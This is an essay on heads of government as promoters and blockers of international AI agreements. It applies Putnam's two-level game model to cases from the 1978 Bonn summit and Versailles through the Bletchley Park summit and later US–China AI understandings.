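# Heads of government as promoters and blockers of international AI agreements

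## What a head of government does in an international negotiation, and the AI agreements so far

A head of government leads a country's executive and speaks for it abroad. In Britain and India this is the prime minister. In the United States and France it is in practice the president, and in China it is Xi Jinping, who is president and heads the Communist Party, rather than the premier, who formally runs the government. Since 2023 such leaders have endorsed five multilateral texts on artificial intelligence on behalf of their governments, and the American and Chinese presidents have reached several understandings of their own. The events covered here run from the summit that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to the G20 proposal of Andy Burnham, a later British prime minister, in late 2026.

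The AI record fits badly with the convenient shorthand, often used in writing on diplomacy, that treats each country as a single actor with a single interest. The United States endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but declined to sign the Paris one fifteen months later, after a new president had taken office. The texts also differed, so the change of president may not be the whole explanation, and working out how much of the shift was due to the leader takes some theory.

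### The two-level game

Most of that theory goes back to the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) starts from the Bonn economic summit of 1978. The Western economies were still recovering from the first oil shock, and the Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the weaker ones recover. The Germans and Japanese replied that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and the Germans complained loudly about American oil imports. In the deal reached at Bonn, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of GNP, President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. Their governments then carried out nearly all of these commitments.

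Putnam argues that each government already contained a faction that wanted what foreign governments were demanding but was losing the domestic argument. In Bonn, officials in the chancellor's office and the trade unions favoured a stimulus, but the Finance Ministry, the junior coalition party and the central bank were blocking it. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and, in Putnam's words, "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately liked. The Japanese trade ministry used American pressure against the finance ministry, and American negotiators occasionally invited foreigners to put more pressure on Washington over oil. On this account, neither the foreign pressure nor the domestic faction would have been enough alone. Putnam admits that this counterfactual is hard to establish, though the later policy record fits it.

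Putnam called the pattern a two-level game. A leader sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with legislators, party figures, agencies and interest groups, and a deal has to satisfy both. In the simplest version of the model, the chief negotiator, who links the two tables, has no opinions and only looks for a deal the domestic side will pass. Putnam later drops this assumption because a leader who dislikes a deal can block it.

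Ratification, in his usage, covers any domestic approval that an agreement needs. It can be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds vote of the US Senate on treaties, but it can also be informal. If a government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed even though nobody voted. Ratification doesn't have to be democratic either. The Japanese military, for example, had a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Whoever ratifies can only accept or reject the agreement, because an amendment reopens the talks abroad.

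A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that its domestic groups would accept. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely, but they also make a leader easier to push into concessions. Putnam pictures the possible deals between two countries, X and Y, as points on a line, with X's ideal at one end and Y's at the other. Each country has a minimum, which is the worst deal that it could get approved at home, and any deal between the two minimums is possible. If Y's legislature starts to require a bigger majority, Y's minimum moves towards Y's ideal. This rules out the deals that were worst for Y, and Y's negotiator can truthfully tell X that they would never pass. If Y's minimum moves past X's, no deal is possible.

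Less obviously, division at home can help a leader negotiate. Suppose there are two possible deals, A and B. Of the people whose approval matters, 45 percent want A but would rather have no deal than B, 45 percent want B but would rather have no deal than A, and 10 percent prefer B but would accept either. Either deal would then beat no deal by 55 to 45. If instead 90 percent wanted A and would reject B, only A could pass. The leader of the divided country therefore has more deals to bargain with, which was roughly Schmidt's position in 1978.

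### The texts so far

The table lists the main AI texts at leaders' level. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, and Japan chaired it in 2023.

| Date | Host or parties | Type of text | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Japan, for the G7 (Hiroshima process) | Leaders' statement, with voluntary principles and a code of conduct for AI developers | 7 countries and the EU |
| November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Non-binding declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
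| May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK (Seoul) | Non-binding declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi (Lima) | Understanding on nuclear weapons; a US readout and a Chinese summary | 2 |
| February 2025 | France (Paris) | Non-binding declaration | 61 countries and regional blocs |
| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | Non-binding declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund |
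| May 2026 | Trump and Xi (Beijing) | Agreement to hold a formal AI dialogue; separate accounts of the summit | 2 |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi (Washington) | Dialogue and incident channel; separate US and Chinese lists of outcomes | 2 |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi (Shenzhen) | Understanding on military AI; accounts by a US minister and Chinese state media | 2 |

The Bletchley names come from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the totals for Seoul and Paris from *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. India's total rose from 88 on 21 February 2026 to 91 in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), after three more countries joined. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, including IFAD, a United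 Nations fund for agricultural development. Governments that can join a text days later, or almost a year later as New Zealand did, are probably not taking on much when they sign, so a long list of endorsers doesn't necessarily show strong commitment.

The US–China entries are difficult for a different reason, because each government published its own account and the two can differ. After the Washington summit, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Foreign Ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). After the Beijing summit in May, the White House named rare earths explicitly and China's main diplomatic readout did not, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out. Confirmation of the planned AI dialogue came from Beijing, according to the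 South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

### Why a leader can sign alone, and what that costs

None of these texts is a treaty, so none needed a legislative vote. The best-known binding instrument on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024, did not come out of a leaders' summit. In the Bletchley declaration, governments "affirm" and "resolve", and they undertake to act "as appropriate" while recognising that their approaches may differ. The only date they set is for their next meeting, in 2024. The New Delhi declaration uses the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" three times, and governments "take note" of most of its initiatives, which means they acknowledge them without promising to act. After agreeing to the Bletchley declaration, the British government described the outcome to Parliament in a written statement.

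The legal form is only part of the reason. Putnam observes that fewer domestic groups fight over international monetary policy than over trade, partly because monetary policy is complex and opaque, and he cites the negotiation scholar Gilbert Winham for the view that complexity can strengthen a negotiator against the organisation he represents. AI has so far resembled monetary policy more than trade. Beef farmers know what a tariff cut will cost them, but it is hard to think of a group in either the United States or China that stood to lose when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI is also a new subject, and few parties have built a coalition around a position on it or led their voters to expect one.

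This freedom has limits, which may be tightening. Putnam notes that when an issue becomes politicised, people who are less worried about having no agreement tend to get involved, and the win-set shrinks. Leaders will therefore probably have less room to negotiate on AI as it becomes an election issue. They may also be unable to deliver what they sign, because agreements can need informal ratification from groups outside government. Private companies train the most capable models, and the Bletchley governments assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. A government's signature on a declaration does not compel a company to open its models to testing, so a company that declines could keep its government from delivering on testing, much as the unions in Putnam's example could sink an austerity programme.

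The larger problem with agreements a leader can sign alone is that the next leader can ignore them alone. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to keep a promise but cannot get it ratified. A successor who drops a predecessor's declaration fits neither category well, because the new leader never made the promise and no statute or treaty stands in the way. Biden reached the Lima understanding during his lame-duck period, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) noted at the time. Two months later, Donald Trump's government replaced his and was free to ignore the understanding.

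A leader who needs nobody's vote to approve an agreement also lacks a useful bargaining argument. A president who needs the Senate's approval can tell the other side that sixty-seven senators must be satisfied, as Carter's negotiators told Panama during the canal talks.

The Bonn package, which was also a set of political pledges, suggests that non-binding texts can still have value. Germany and Japan had irreversibly enacted their shares more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, so he could have accepted the benefits of their concessions and done nothing. Yet hardly anyone in his administration, whether for or against the oil pledge, treated it as irrelevant, because breaking it would have done political and diplomatic damage. But the Bonn pledges had numbers and dates attached, so everybody could see whether a government had kept them, and Carter was still in office when his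 fell due for decision. AI declarations rarely contain pledges that are so easy to check. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in Washington comes closer, because outsiders can at least find out whether the channel exists and whether the next exchange took place. The American fact sheet also set a deadline of November 2026 for that exchange, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

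### Who acts for a leader

Leaders spend a day or two at a summit, and other people do most of the negotiating. The officials who prepare the summit are called sherpas, and they are not always neutral. Dieter Hiss, the German sherpa in 1978, was one of those who thought a stimulus would be good for Germany regardless of the summit. He later wrote that summits change national policy only insofar as they shift opinion at home, which can be enough to turn a blocked minority into a majority.

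A leader may also send a personal envoy for a single task. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to persuade Schmidt that Congress would never accept immediate decontrol of oil prices but that decontrol by 1981 was possible. Byrd was a shrewd choice because he was himself a member of Congress. Foreign governments generally prefer to deal with the head of government in person. Putnam thinks they are right, because a higher-ranking negotiator has more favours to hand out and more goodwill at home, and so a better chance of getting the deal accepted.

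Ministers and deputies have often been the visible actors in AI diplomacy. The countries at Bletchley reached their agreement on the first day, while the Technology Secretary was opening the summit, according to the UK government (2023). Vice-President JD Vance represented the United States in Paris. Before the Washington summit, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in talks with China.

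A workable rule is to count such acts as the leader's own if the leader ordered them beforehand or adopted them afterwards. Adoption can include letting a well-publicised decision stand when the leader could easily have reversed it. By that rule, the American refusal in Paris was Trump's, although Vance was the one in the room, and the Bletchley declaration was Sunak's, whoever drafted it. A minister's opinion can't safely be attributed to the leader before the leader has decided. This applies to Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had differed over chip restrictions on China. Bessent played this down by saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

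The rule is easiest to apply when the leader's office has put the result in writing. After Lima, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in a briefing published by the White House (2024) that the two countries had never before made such a statement about nuclear weapons. That was his interpretation, but the commitment itself is in the official readout from the White House (2024), and a Chinese government summary repeated it, as Dawn reported. The record from Shenzhen is less clear. Bessent told an American television channel that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, in the version carried by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more generally that AI should remain "under human control". It seems fair to credit both presidents with the general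 principle, but the wording about major military operations comes, for now, only from Bessent.

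## How a leader's own preferences widen or narrow what can be agreed

Once Putnam drops the assumption that the chief negotiator has no preferences, he has to ask what leaders gain from negotiating, since it takes time, carries political risk and competes with other priorities. Leaders' motives matter because two countries with overlapping win-sets can still fail to agree if one leader dislikes every deal in the overlap.

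### What leaders gain by signing or refusing

Putnam gives three reasons why leaders negotiate. Many hope to gain politically at home, either because voters reward a leader who concludes an agreement or because its results, such as faster growth or lower defence spending, will be popular. Some want outside help with a domestic fight, as Schmidt did in 1978. Others believe the agreement is good for the country, and Putnam thinks this best explains why Carter worked so hard for the Panama Canal Treaty. The treaty does not seem to have helped Carter politically, since his White House had to offer wavering senators inducements such as public works projects.

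Outsiders often struggle to tell these motives apart. When Italy negotiated with the International Monetary Fund in 1974 and 1977, Italian conservatives used the Fund's demands to push through policies they could not have passed alone. The economist Luigi Spaventa, whom Putnam cites, thought even the unions and the Communists favoured the austerity measures and found the Fund's demands useful in dealing with their own members. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that American presidents' idea of the national interest is hard to separate from their personality, priorities and the next election.

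When the motives conflict, Putnam expects leaders to put domestic politics first, because they usually depend on their standing at home to stay in office. The political scientist Helen Milner simplified further in *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997), assuming that executives mainly want to keep their jobs and so care about the economy and the interest groups that support them. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes leaders as politicians first and only later, perhaps, statesmen, because most of them rose through skill in domestic politics. Its example is Ronald Reagan, who needed a peace plan for his 1980 campaign because 46 percent of respondents in a Gallup survey thought Carter was more likely to keep the country out of war.

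Milner's assumption is attractive because researchers can look up election dates and polling figures but not convictions. But it gives little guidance on a leader who is about to leave office anyway, as Biden was when he reached the Lima understanding, and it can't easily explain why two leaders who face similar voters choose differently. Leaders who don't face voters are another problem for it. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), an article in *International Security*, points out that earlier work on which leaders make peace concentrated on elected ones, although most international rivalries include at least one leader who faces no meaningful electoral check. Xi presumably wants to stay in power too, but the people who could remove him are senior party figures, and outsiders know much less about what they want than about what American voters want.

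Even leaders who think only about office will disagree about a deal if they depend on different supporters. Putnam describes a leader's existing policy positions and coalition as a fixed investment, which the leader will be reluctant to write off for an agreement. He imagines a trade deal that helps Silicon Valley and hurts the Pennsylvania steel town of Aliquippa. Reagan could easily have added young Californian professionals to his supporters and had no hope of winning over the steelworkers. Walter Mondale, the Democrat who ran against him in 1984, might have found it difficult or even impossible to benefit politically from the same deal. Similarly, a Christian Democratic government in West Germany could perhaps have asked the United States to deploy neutron bombs there in 1978, but Schmidt's Social Democrats could hardly have done so. A deal that could be ratified may therefore still be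 unattractive to a leader who would have to build a new coalition for it.

Most leaders do not yet have such a coalition to protect on AI, so their personal views have probably mattered more than they would have on trade.

A leader can also gain politically without agreeing to much. Putnam notes that appearing on the world stage gives heads of government an advantage over their domestic opponents. He suspected that the Western summits of his day had drifted towards publicity because leaders could enjoy the attention without the burdens of a serious agreement. He adds that a leader can sometimes benefit at home by loudly rejecting a deal that others offer. He makes this point only in a footnote, but it applies well to non-binding texts, because a leader who refuses one gives up no concrete benefit and may please supporters who dislike foreign commitments.

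### Wilson and the Treaty of Versailles

A leader who dislikes a deal can effectively veto it. The leader on the other side can too, so the bargaining range can be much narrower than the overlap between the two win-sets. Putnam's main example is Woodrow Wilson, who negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and then kept the United States from ratifying it.

The Treaty of Versailles set the terms of peace with Germany and founded the League of Nations, which President Woodrow Wilson had championed. It needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where Republicans led by Henry Cabot Lodge wanted to attach reservations. Under the most disputed one, the United States would have no duty to defend other League members unless Congress approved in each case. Putnam, citing the historian Thomas Bailey, reports that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured ratification with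 certain reservations, and that Britain and France would have accepted them. Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing."

The voting record supports this reading. In the Senate's last vote, in March 1920, the treaty with reservations fell seven votes short, with 49 senators in favor and 35 against. Wilson had urged Democrats to reject this version, and 23 of the 35 opponents were Democrats. If seven of them had ignored him, the Senate would have approved the treaty, although Wilson could still have refused to ratify it.

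Wilson's role is easy to overstate. The Virginia Quarterly Review observes that writers have thoroughly personalised the Versailles negotiations ever since John Maynard Keynes, whose book on the peace sold because of its clashing personalities. Lodge had choices too, and Putnam suggests that he may have opposed the treaty in the hope of getting a second version he liked better. Wilson hoped to turn the 1920 presidential election into a referendum on the League, so he may have thought he was choosing between a damaged treaty now and a sound one later. He had also suffered a severe stroke in October 1919, and nobody knows how far it hardened his position. The 80 percent figure for the public can only be a rough estimate, because modern opinion polling began in the 1930s. Still, whatever his reasons, Wilson would probably have got the treaty through if he had told Democrats to accept the reservations.

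Woodrow Wilson wanted an agreement more than almost anybody, yet he blocked one. He campaigned across the country for the Treaty of Versailles, hoping that wider public involvement would carry it through the Senate, but he rejected the version that could pass. A leader's enthusiasm for an agreement in general is therefore a poor guide to whether the leader will accept the one on offer.

### Agents, doves and hawks

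A leader's acceptability set contains all the agreements that the leader personally prefers to no agreement. Andrew Moravcsik used the concept in his introduction to Evans, Jacobson and Putnam's *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of eleven studies of bargaining on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. He sorted leaders into three types by comparing their preferences with those of domestic groups. An agent wants roughly what the domestic groups want. A dove would accept deals closer to the other side's position than those groups would. A hawk holds out for more than they require.

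These labels describe only how far a leader's position is from the other side's. If one country wants weak limits on AI and another wants strict ones, a leader of the strict country who insists on the most severe limits is a hawk in Moravcsik's sense, even if the motive is peaceful. Wilson was closer to a dove, because he wanted the treaty that foreign governments had already signed, while the Senate wanted to pull it back towards American preferences. Doves can evidently block agreements too, by refusing the weaker deal that their own side would ratify.

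More often, dovish leaders run into trouble at home, while hawkish leaders obstruct agreement abroad. Putnam gives two cases in which leaders were more hawkish than many of their citizens. In early 1987 European publics were readier than their leaders to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's "double-zero" proposal on nuclear missiles, and in the early 1970s politically active Americans were more eager than the Nixon administration for a negotiated end to the Vietnam War. Such leaders can normally hold out, and Putnam notes in passing that this may be easier for a hard-line leader who is popular at home. But if refusing a deal would endanger the leader's job and the foreign government knows it, that government can demand more. Putnam thinks that discontent in the United States clearly affected the terms reached at the Paris talks on Vietnam.

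*Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that a foreign adversary has reason to concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition. If the dove comes home with nothing, voters may replace him with someone less willing to make concessions, and the adversary will have to negotiate with that person next. The argument holds only if the adversary expects further negotiations and believes its concessions could keep the dove in office.

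Evans and colleagues argue that international bargains driven by domestic political agendas can collapse when leaders ignore the influence of domestic constituencies. In the concluding chapter, Peter Evans found that leaders tended to be freest to follow their own preferences early on, when they were deciding what to negotiate about, and to lose that freedom as affected groups mobilised, a pattern that fits the record on AI so far.

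If domestic constraints strengthen a negotiator, a leader might want to give someone else a veto over an agreement and then blame that person for being difficult. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, used a formal model to work out when this benefits the leader. When the foreign government is unsure what the leader wants, the leader will not grant a veto to someone whose preferences are too far from the leader's own. But this rules out only people with extreme preferences, and a surprisingly wide range of others would receive a veto. Granting a veto is useful partly because it gives the foreign government information that the leader could not convey as well by talking. In Evans's case studies, however, leaders seldom tried to constrain themselves and gained little when they did. Perhaps real leaders dislike giving up control more than the model assumes, or perhaps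 foreign governments don't believe them.

The case studies may also exaggerate how much depends on the leader, because they looked mainly at what leaders do. Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, criticised the approach for focusing almost entirely on how chief negotiators manipulate the game and paying too little attention to allies. He studied the 1980s talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe. The Reagan administration offered to cancel its planned deployment if the Soviet Union gave up its own missiles of this kind, a proposal known as the zero option. Knopf argues that European governments and protesters helped bring about this offer by strengthening one side of the debate inside the American administration. Of the 23 people he interviewed for a wider project on arms control, 17 raised these missiles or European pressure without prompting. Interviews years later can't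 show how much the pressure mattered, but they suggest that even a conservative president with strong views did not set his opening position alone.

### An illustration with numbers

A small model with invented numbers shows how a leader's preferences and the domestic win-set together determine which deals are possible. Suppose that countries A and B are negotiating limits on advanced AI, with strictness measured from 0 (no agreement) to 10. A's domestic groups will accept any limit up to 6. B's groups want strict limits and will accept nothing below 3, because they think a weaker agreement isn't worth having. If both leaders were simply agents of these groups, any deal from 3 to 6 would be possible.

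A's leader now has an ideal point, i, which is the strictness they would choose if nobody else had a say. The further a deal lies from i, the less the leader likes it. The leader also receives a political reward b for signing any agreement and a reward r for refusing. B's leader remains an agent throughout.

Signing a deal of strictness x is worth b minus the distance between x and i. Refusing leaves strictness at 0, which is i away from the ideal, so refusing is worth r − i. For a deal stricter than the leader's ideal, the distance is x − i, and the leader signs if

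b − (x − i) ≥ r − i.

Rearranging gives x ≤ 2i + b − r, where the right-hand side is the strictest deal the leader will accept. If r is larger than b, there is also a lower limit, r − b, because a very weak deal isn't worth giving up the reward for refusing. The lower limit doesn't affect the cases below, since B already rejects anything under 3.

| Ideal point (i) | Reward for signing (b) | Reward for refusing (r) | Leader's upper limit | Possible deals |
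|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | None |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | None |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 to 6 |

A leader with an ideal point of 1 blocks every deal, although A's own groups would accept half of the scale. If signing brings a reward of 2, the same leader will accept deals from 3 to 4 without having changed their mind about AI. A leader with an ideal point of 2.5 will accept deals up to 5 without a reward, but a reward of 2.5 for refusing is enough to block agreement again. A leader with an ideal point of 4 would personally accept limits as strict as 8, but A's domestic groups will not accept limits above 6. Replacing this leader with an even keener one would therefore achieve nothing, whereas persuading the groups to accept stricter limits would widen the range of possible deals.

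In the formula, a change of conviction also moves the limit further than a reward of the same size. Raising i by one moves the limit by two, because it makes a strict deal more attractive and no deal less attractive, while raising b by one moves it by only one. The exact ratio shouldn't be given too much weight, since votes and strictness have no common unit, but changing a leader's view of the problem may achieve more for the same effort than offering a bigger ceremony.

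A penalty for refusing works the same way as a reward for signing. If voters would punish the leader whose ideal point is 1 for walking away, r becomes negative. With r at −2, the deals from 3 to 4 become possible, just as they did with a signing reward of 2. Putnam makes this point about leaders whose jobs depend on reaching agreement.

Other governments can't observe i, b and r separately, so leaders with different preferences can look the same to them at signing. A leader with an ideal point of 1 and a signing reward of 3 has the same upper limit, 5, as a leader with an ideal point of 2.5 and no reward. If both sign a deal at 4, their preferences differ once any political reward has been received. The leader who wanted 2.5 still prefers the deal to nothing, since 4 is only 1.5 away from 2.5. The leader who wanted 1 is three points from the ideal but would be one point away without the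 agreement, and so would rather let it lapse unless breaking it would bring serious consequences. The same holds for a successor with an ideal point of 1 who never received a reward for signing. A signature that a leader gives mainly for the publicity is therefore worth less to the other side than one that reflects what the leader believes.

The model is too simple. It covers one issue and two countries, and it treats the domestic groups' limit as fixed, although a leader can sometimes talk supporters into or out of a deal. It also treats b as the same for every agreement, which is probably wrong for a treaty that imposes real burdens but roughly right for a summit declaration. When b is constant, a reluctant leader has a reason to sign the weakest text that still counts as an agreement, which in this model is 3.

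### Entrepreneurs and spoilers

In the model, a range of deals is already available. In practice, making a deal available often takes work, and a leader who spends effort and political resources to create an agreement that would not otherwise be on offer is an entrepreneur. The term comes partly from Oran Young, a scholar of international environmental agreements. His *Political Leadership and Regime Formation* (1991) treats leadership as something individuals do and distinguishes three forms of it. Structural leaders turn their country's power into bargaining leverage, for instance by offering rewards or threatening to withhold them. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to shape the agenda, draw attention to an issue, invent options and broker deals. Intellectual leaders supply the ideas through which the other participants understand the problem.

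Heads of government can do all of this, but not equally well. An American or Chinese president has structural power that a British or French leader lacks, so the leader of a middle-sized country usually has to rely on hosting, drafting and persuasion. Few heads of government are intellectual leaders in Young's sense, especially on a technical subject, and they tend to borrow ideas from scientists, officials and companies. Young thought that much of what leadership achieves comes from combining its different forms. A host who is a skilful entrepreneurial leader can therefore still fail for lack of leverage over the largest powers.

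A spoiler, by contrast, prevents or weakens an agreement that other parties, and perhaps the leader's own domestic groups, would accept. The word became common in political science through Stephen Stedman's 1997 article on civil wars, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*. The article defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Much of it is about how outsiders should manage them. Stedman also held that spoilers exist only once there is a peace process, meaning that at least two of the warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a settlement.

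Applying Stedman's term "spoiler" to AI diplomacy stretches it a good deal, because nobody uses violence to stop an AI declaration. It is harder to say whether the term is fair to a leader who never accepted the goal. Stedman studied wars in which most observers agreed that peace was desirable, so calling someone a spoiler required little argument about whether the settlement deserved support. With AI, the value of the agreement is often in dispute. A president who won an election while promising not to restrict AI companies can say, with some justice, that he is keeping a promise to voters and that foreign governments had no right to assume he would join them. Calling him a spoiler seems to take the other side's view of what the negotiation was for.

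If "blocker" meant only a leader who accepted an agreement's goal and then betrayed it, the term would exclude most of the leaders who matter. The countries that wanted the agreement lose it whether the leader who blocked it sincerely opposed it from the start or changed sides halfway through.

The fairest way to decide whether a leader was a spoiler is to judge by effect and leave motives out. This means imagining the same proposal in the same circumstances, but with a leader who would sign anything the domestic groups would accept. The actual leader was a spoiler if the parties would then have reached an agreement, or a stronger one, but not if the domestic groups or another country would have stopped it anyway, even if the leader spoke rudely.

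In the numerical example, the leader with an ideal point of 1 and no rewards is a spoiler, because an agent could have reached a deal anywhere from 3 to 6. If A's groups had accepted limits only up to 2, the same leader would have made no difference. Wilson was probably a spoiler by this test, and he was also the League's chief entrepreneur, so "spoiler" and "entrepreneur" describe what a leader does in a particular negotiation, not the leader's character.

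For declarations that any country can join or ignore, the test has to include what other countries did. The United States stayed out of the Paris declaration, but dozens of governments endorsed it anyway, so the refusal did not prevent the declaration. The United States could still have weakened it, if the drafters had softened the wording in the hope of an American signature or if other governments took the pledges less seriously after the refusal.

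To apply the test, one needs some idea of what the domestic groups would have accepted. On AI this is often unclear, because many of them had not made up their minds. A popular leader may also have shaped their views. If supporters oppose an agreement only because the president has denounced it, their opposition is no evidence that an agent would have failed, so the relevant position is the one they held before the president spoke. Even a clear result does not show whether the agreement was good. Someone who thinks Lodge's reservations would have crippled the League can accept that Wilson spoiled the treaty and still believe he was right to do so.

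## Convening a negotiation: Sunak and the Bletchley Park summit

In the spring of 2023 AI was already on the agendas of the G7, the OECD and the United Nations, but no government had yet called a major international summit on the dangers of the most capable systems. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister since October 2022, called one, although no treaty required it and no organisation had asked Britain to host. He was an entrepreneur in the sense used above, and what he had to do is fairly easy to see because he started with so little.

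### How Sunak built the summit

Sunak first chose to focus the summit on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Matt Clifford, one of the two envoys he later appointed, explained the choice to MPs on 8 November, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and neither governments nor the developers could predict what those models would be able to do.

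The narrow subject also suited Britain as a middle-sized country. Very few companies could afford to train such models, so Britain had few to persuade, and one of them, Google DeepMind, had its headquarters in London. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and discussed AI with the other G7 leaders at Hiroshima.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to President Biden in Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave no venue, no guest list and no date beyond "this autumn". Asked on the same trip why a country as big as the United States would listen to a "mid-sized" one, Sunak answered that Britain was a global leader in the field, Verdict reported. He put his reputation at risk by announcing the summit before he had any guests, since he could no longer quietly drop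 the idea if other governments ignored it. But the announcement also gave officials and companies a deadline.

Britain then appointed two envoys, Clifford and Jonathan Black, on 10 August, according to Reuters in *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in people starting technology companies, and chaired a government research agency. Black had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and the G20 and a deputy national security adviser. Between them they knew the technology industry and summit diplomacy, and both could say that they spoke for the prime minister. But on the day they were appointed, the law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed what was still unclear: the date, the guests, China's involvement, the summit's intended results and who in the British government was in charge of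 it.

On 24 August 2023, Sunak's government named the dates of the summit, 1 and 2 November, and the venue, Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. On 4 September it published five objectives, and its envoys began formal talks with other countries. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) repeats the objectives, which were a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for further collaboration, safety measures by companies, joint research and a display of AI's benefits. These were modest enough to achieve in two months, and none required a government to accept a limit on AI or pass a law.

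The government published the declaration on the first day of the summit, before the leaders' session, so officials must have settled most of the text beforehand. Clifford told the committee that even the definition of frontier AI had been contentious. He described weekly, then daily, contact with the White House and the US Department of Commerce, and said he had also worked a good deal with the Chinese government. He said the text had to stay "relatively high-level" to secure agreement.

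Sunak made his public preparations for the summit in the last week of October. The government published an analysis of the risks on 25 October, and the next day, in a speech at the Royal Society, he announced a British AI Safety Institute and proposed an international panel of scientists. On 27 October seven leading developers published their safety policies. Much of what the summit would produce was therefore already public in outline when the delegates arrived.

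On 2 November Sunak announced that South Korea and France would host further summits in 2024. Clifford was particularly pleased that the first would come after six months rather than twelve, because companies were releasing models so quickly. But when an MP asked whether these would also be summits about safety, he replied that that would be up to the hosts, who had accepted on that basis. Britain had no means of holding them to it. Clifford left government on 10 November, and Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with him, told MPs that the department had not decided who would lead its work on later summits.

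### The invitation to China

Whether to invite China was the one decision that could have caused Sunak real trouble at home. In June Downing Street spoke only of inviting "like-minded" countries, which suggested it would leave China out, and The Independent reported that senior Conservative MPs were urging Sunak to invite it. In September James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed that the government had invited China. The timing was awkward because, according to HuffPost UK, news had emerged a week earlier that police had arrested a Conservative parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied.

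Cleverly argued on practical grounds that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the countries that led the field. Sunak made a broader argument in his Royal Society speech of 26 October, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He presented the invitation as the right decision, though not the easy one.

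Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to him the same day asking him to reconsider. In the letter, which *City AM* quotes at length in *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she said she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation. She argued that the Chinese state used technology to oppress its people and saw AI as a means of control, and that nobody could reasonably expect it to abide by what the summit agreed. She added that the government's decision to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks should have guided the guest list. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, as saying that the government's stance "smells of appeasement". Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who also wanted a tougher policy on China, nevertheless called the invitation broadly good news, though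 he warned that China might learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

Truss and Duncan Smith could not vote to stop the invitation to China. They relied mainly on publicity, which had little effect, partly because the party was divided. The choice seems to have been Sunak's own more than most decisions about the summit were. Before she lost office in October 2022, Truss had been preparing to label China a "threat", and it is hard to imagine her inviting Chinese officials to Bletchley Park a year later.

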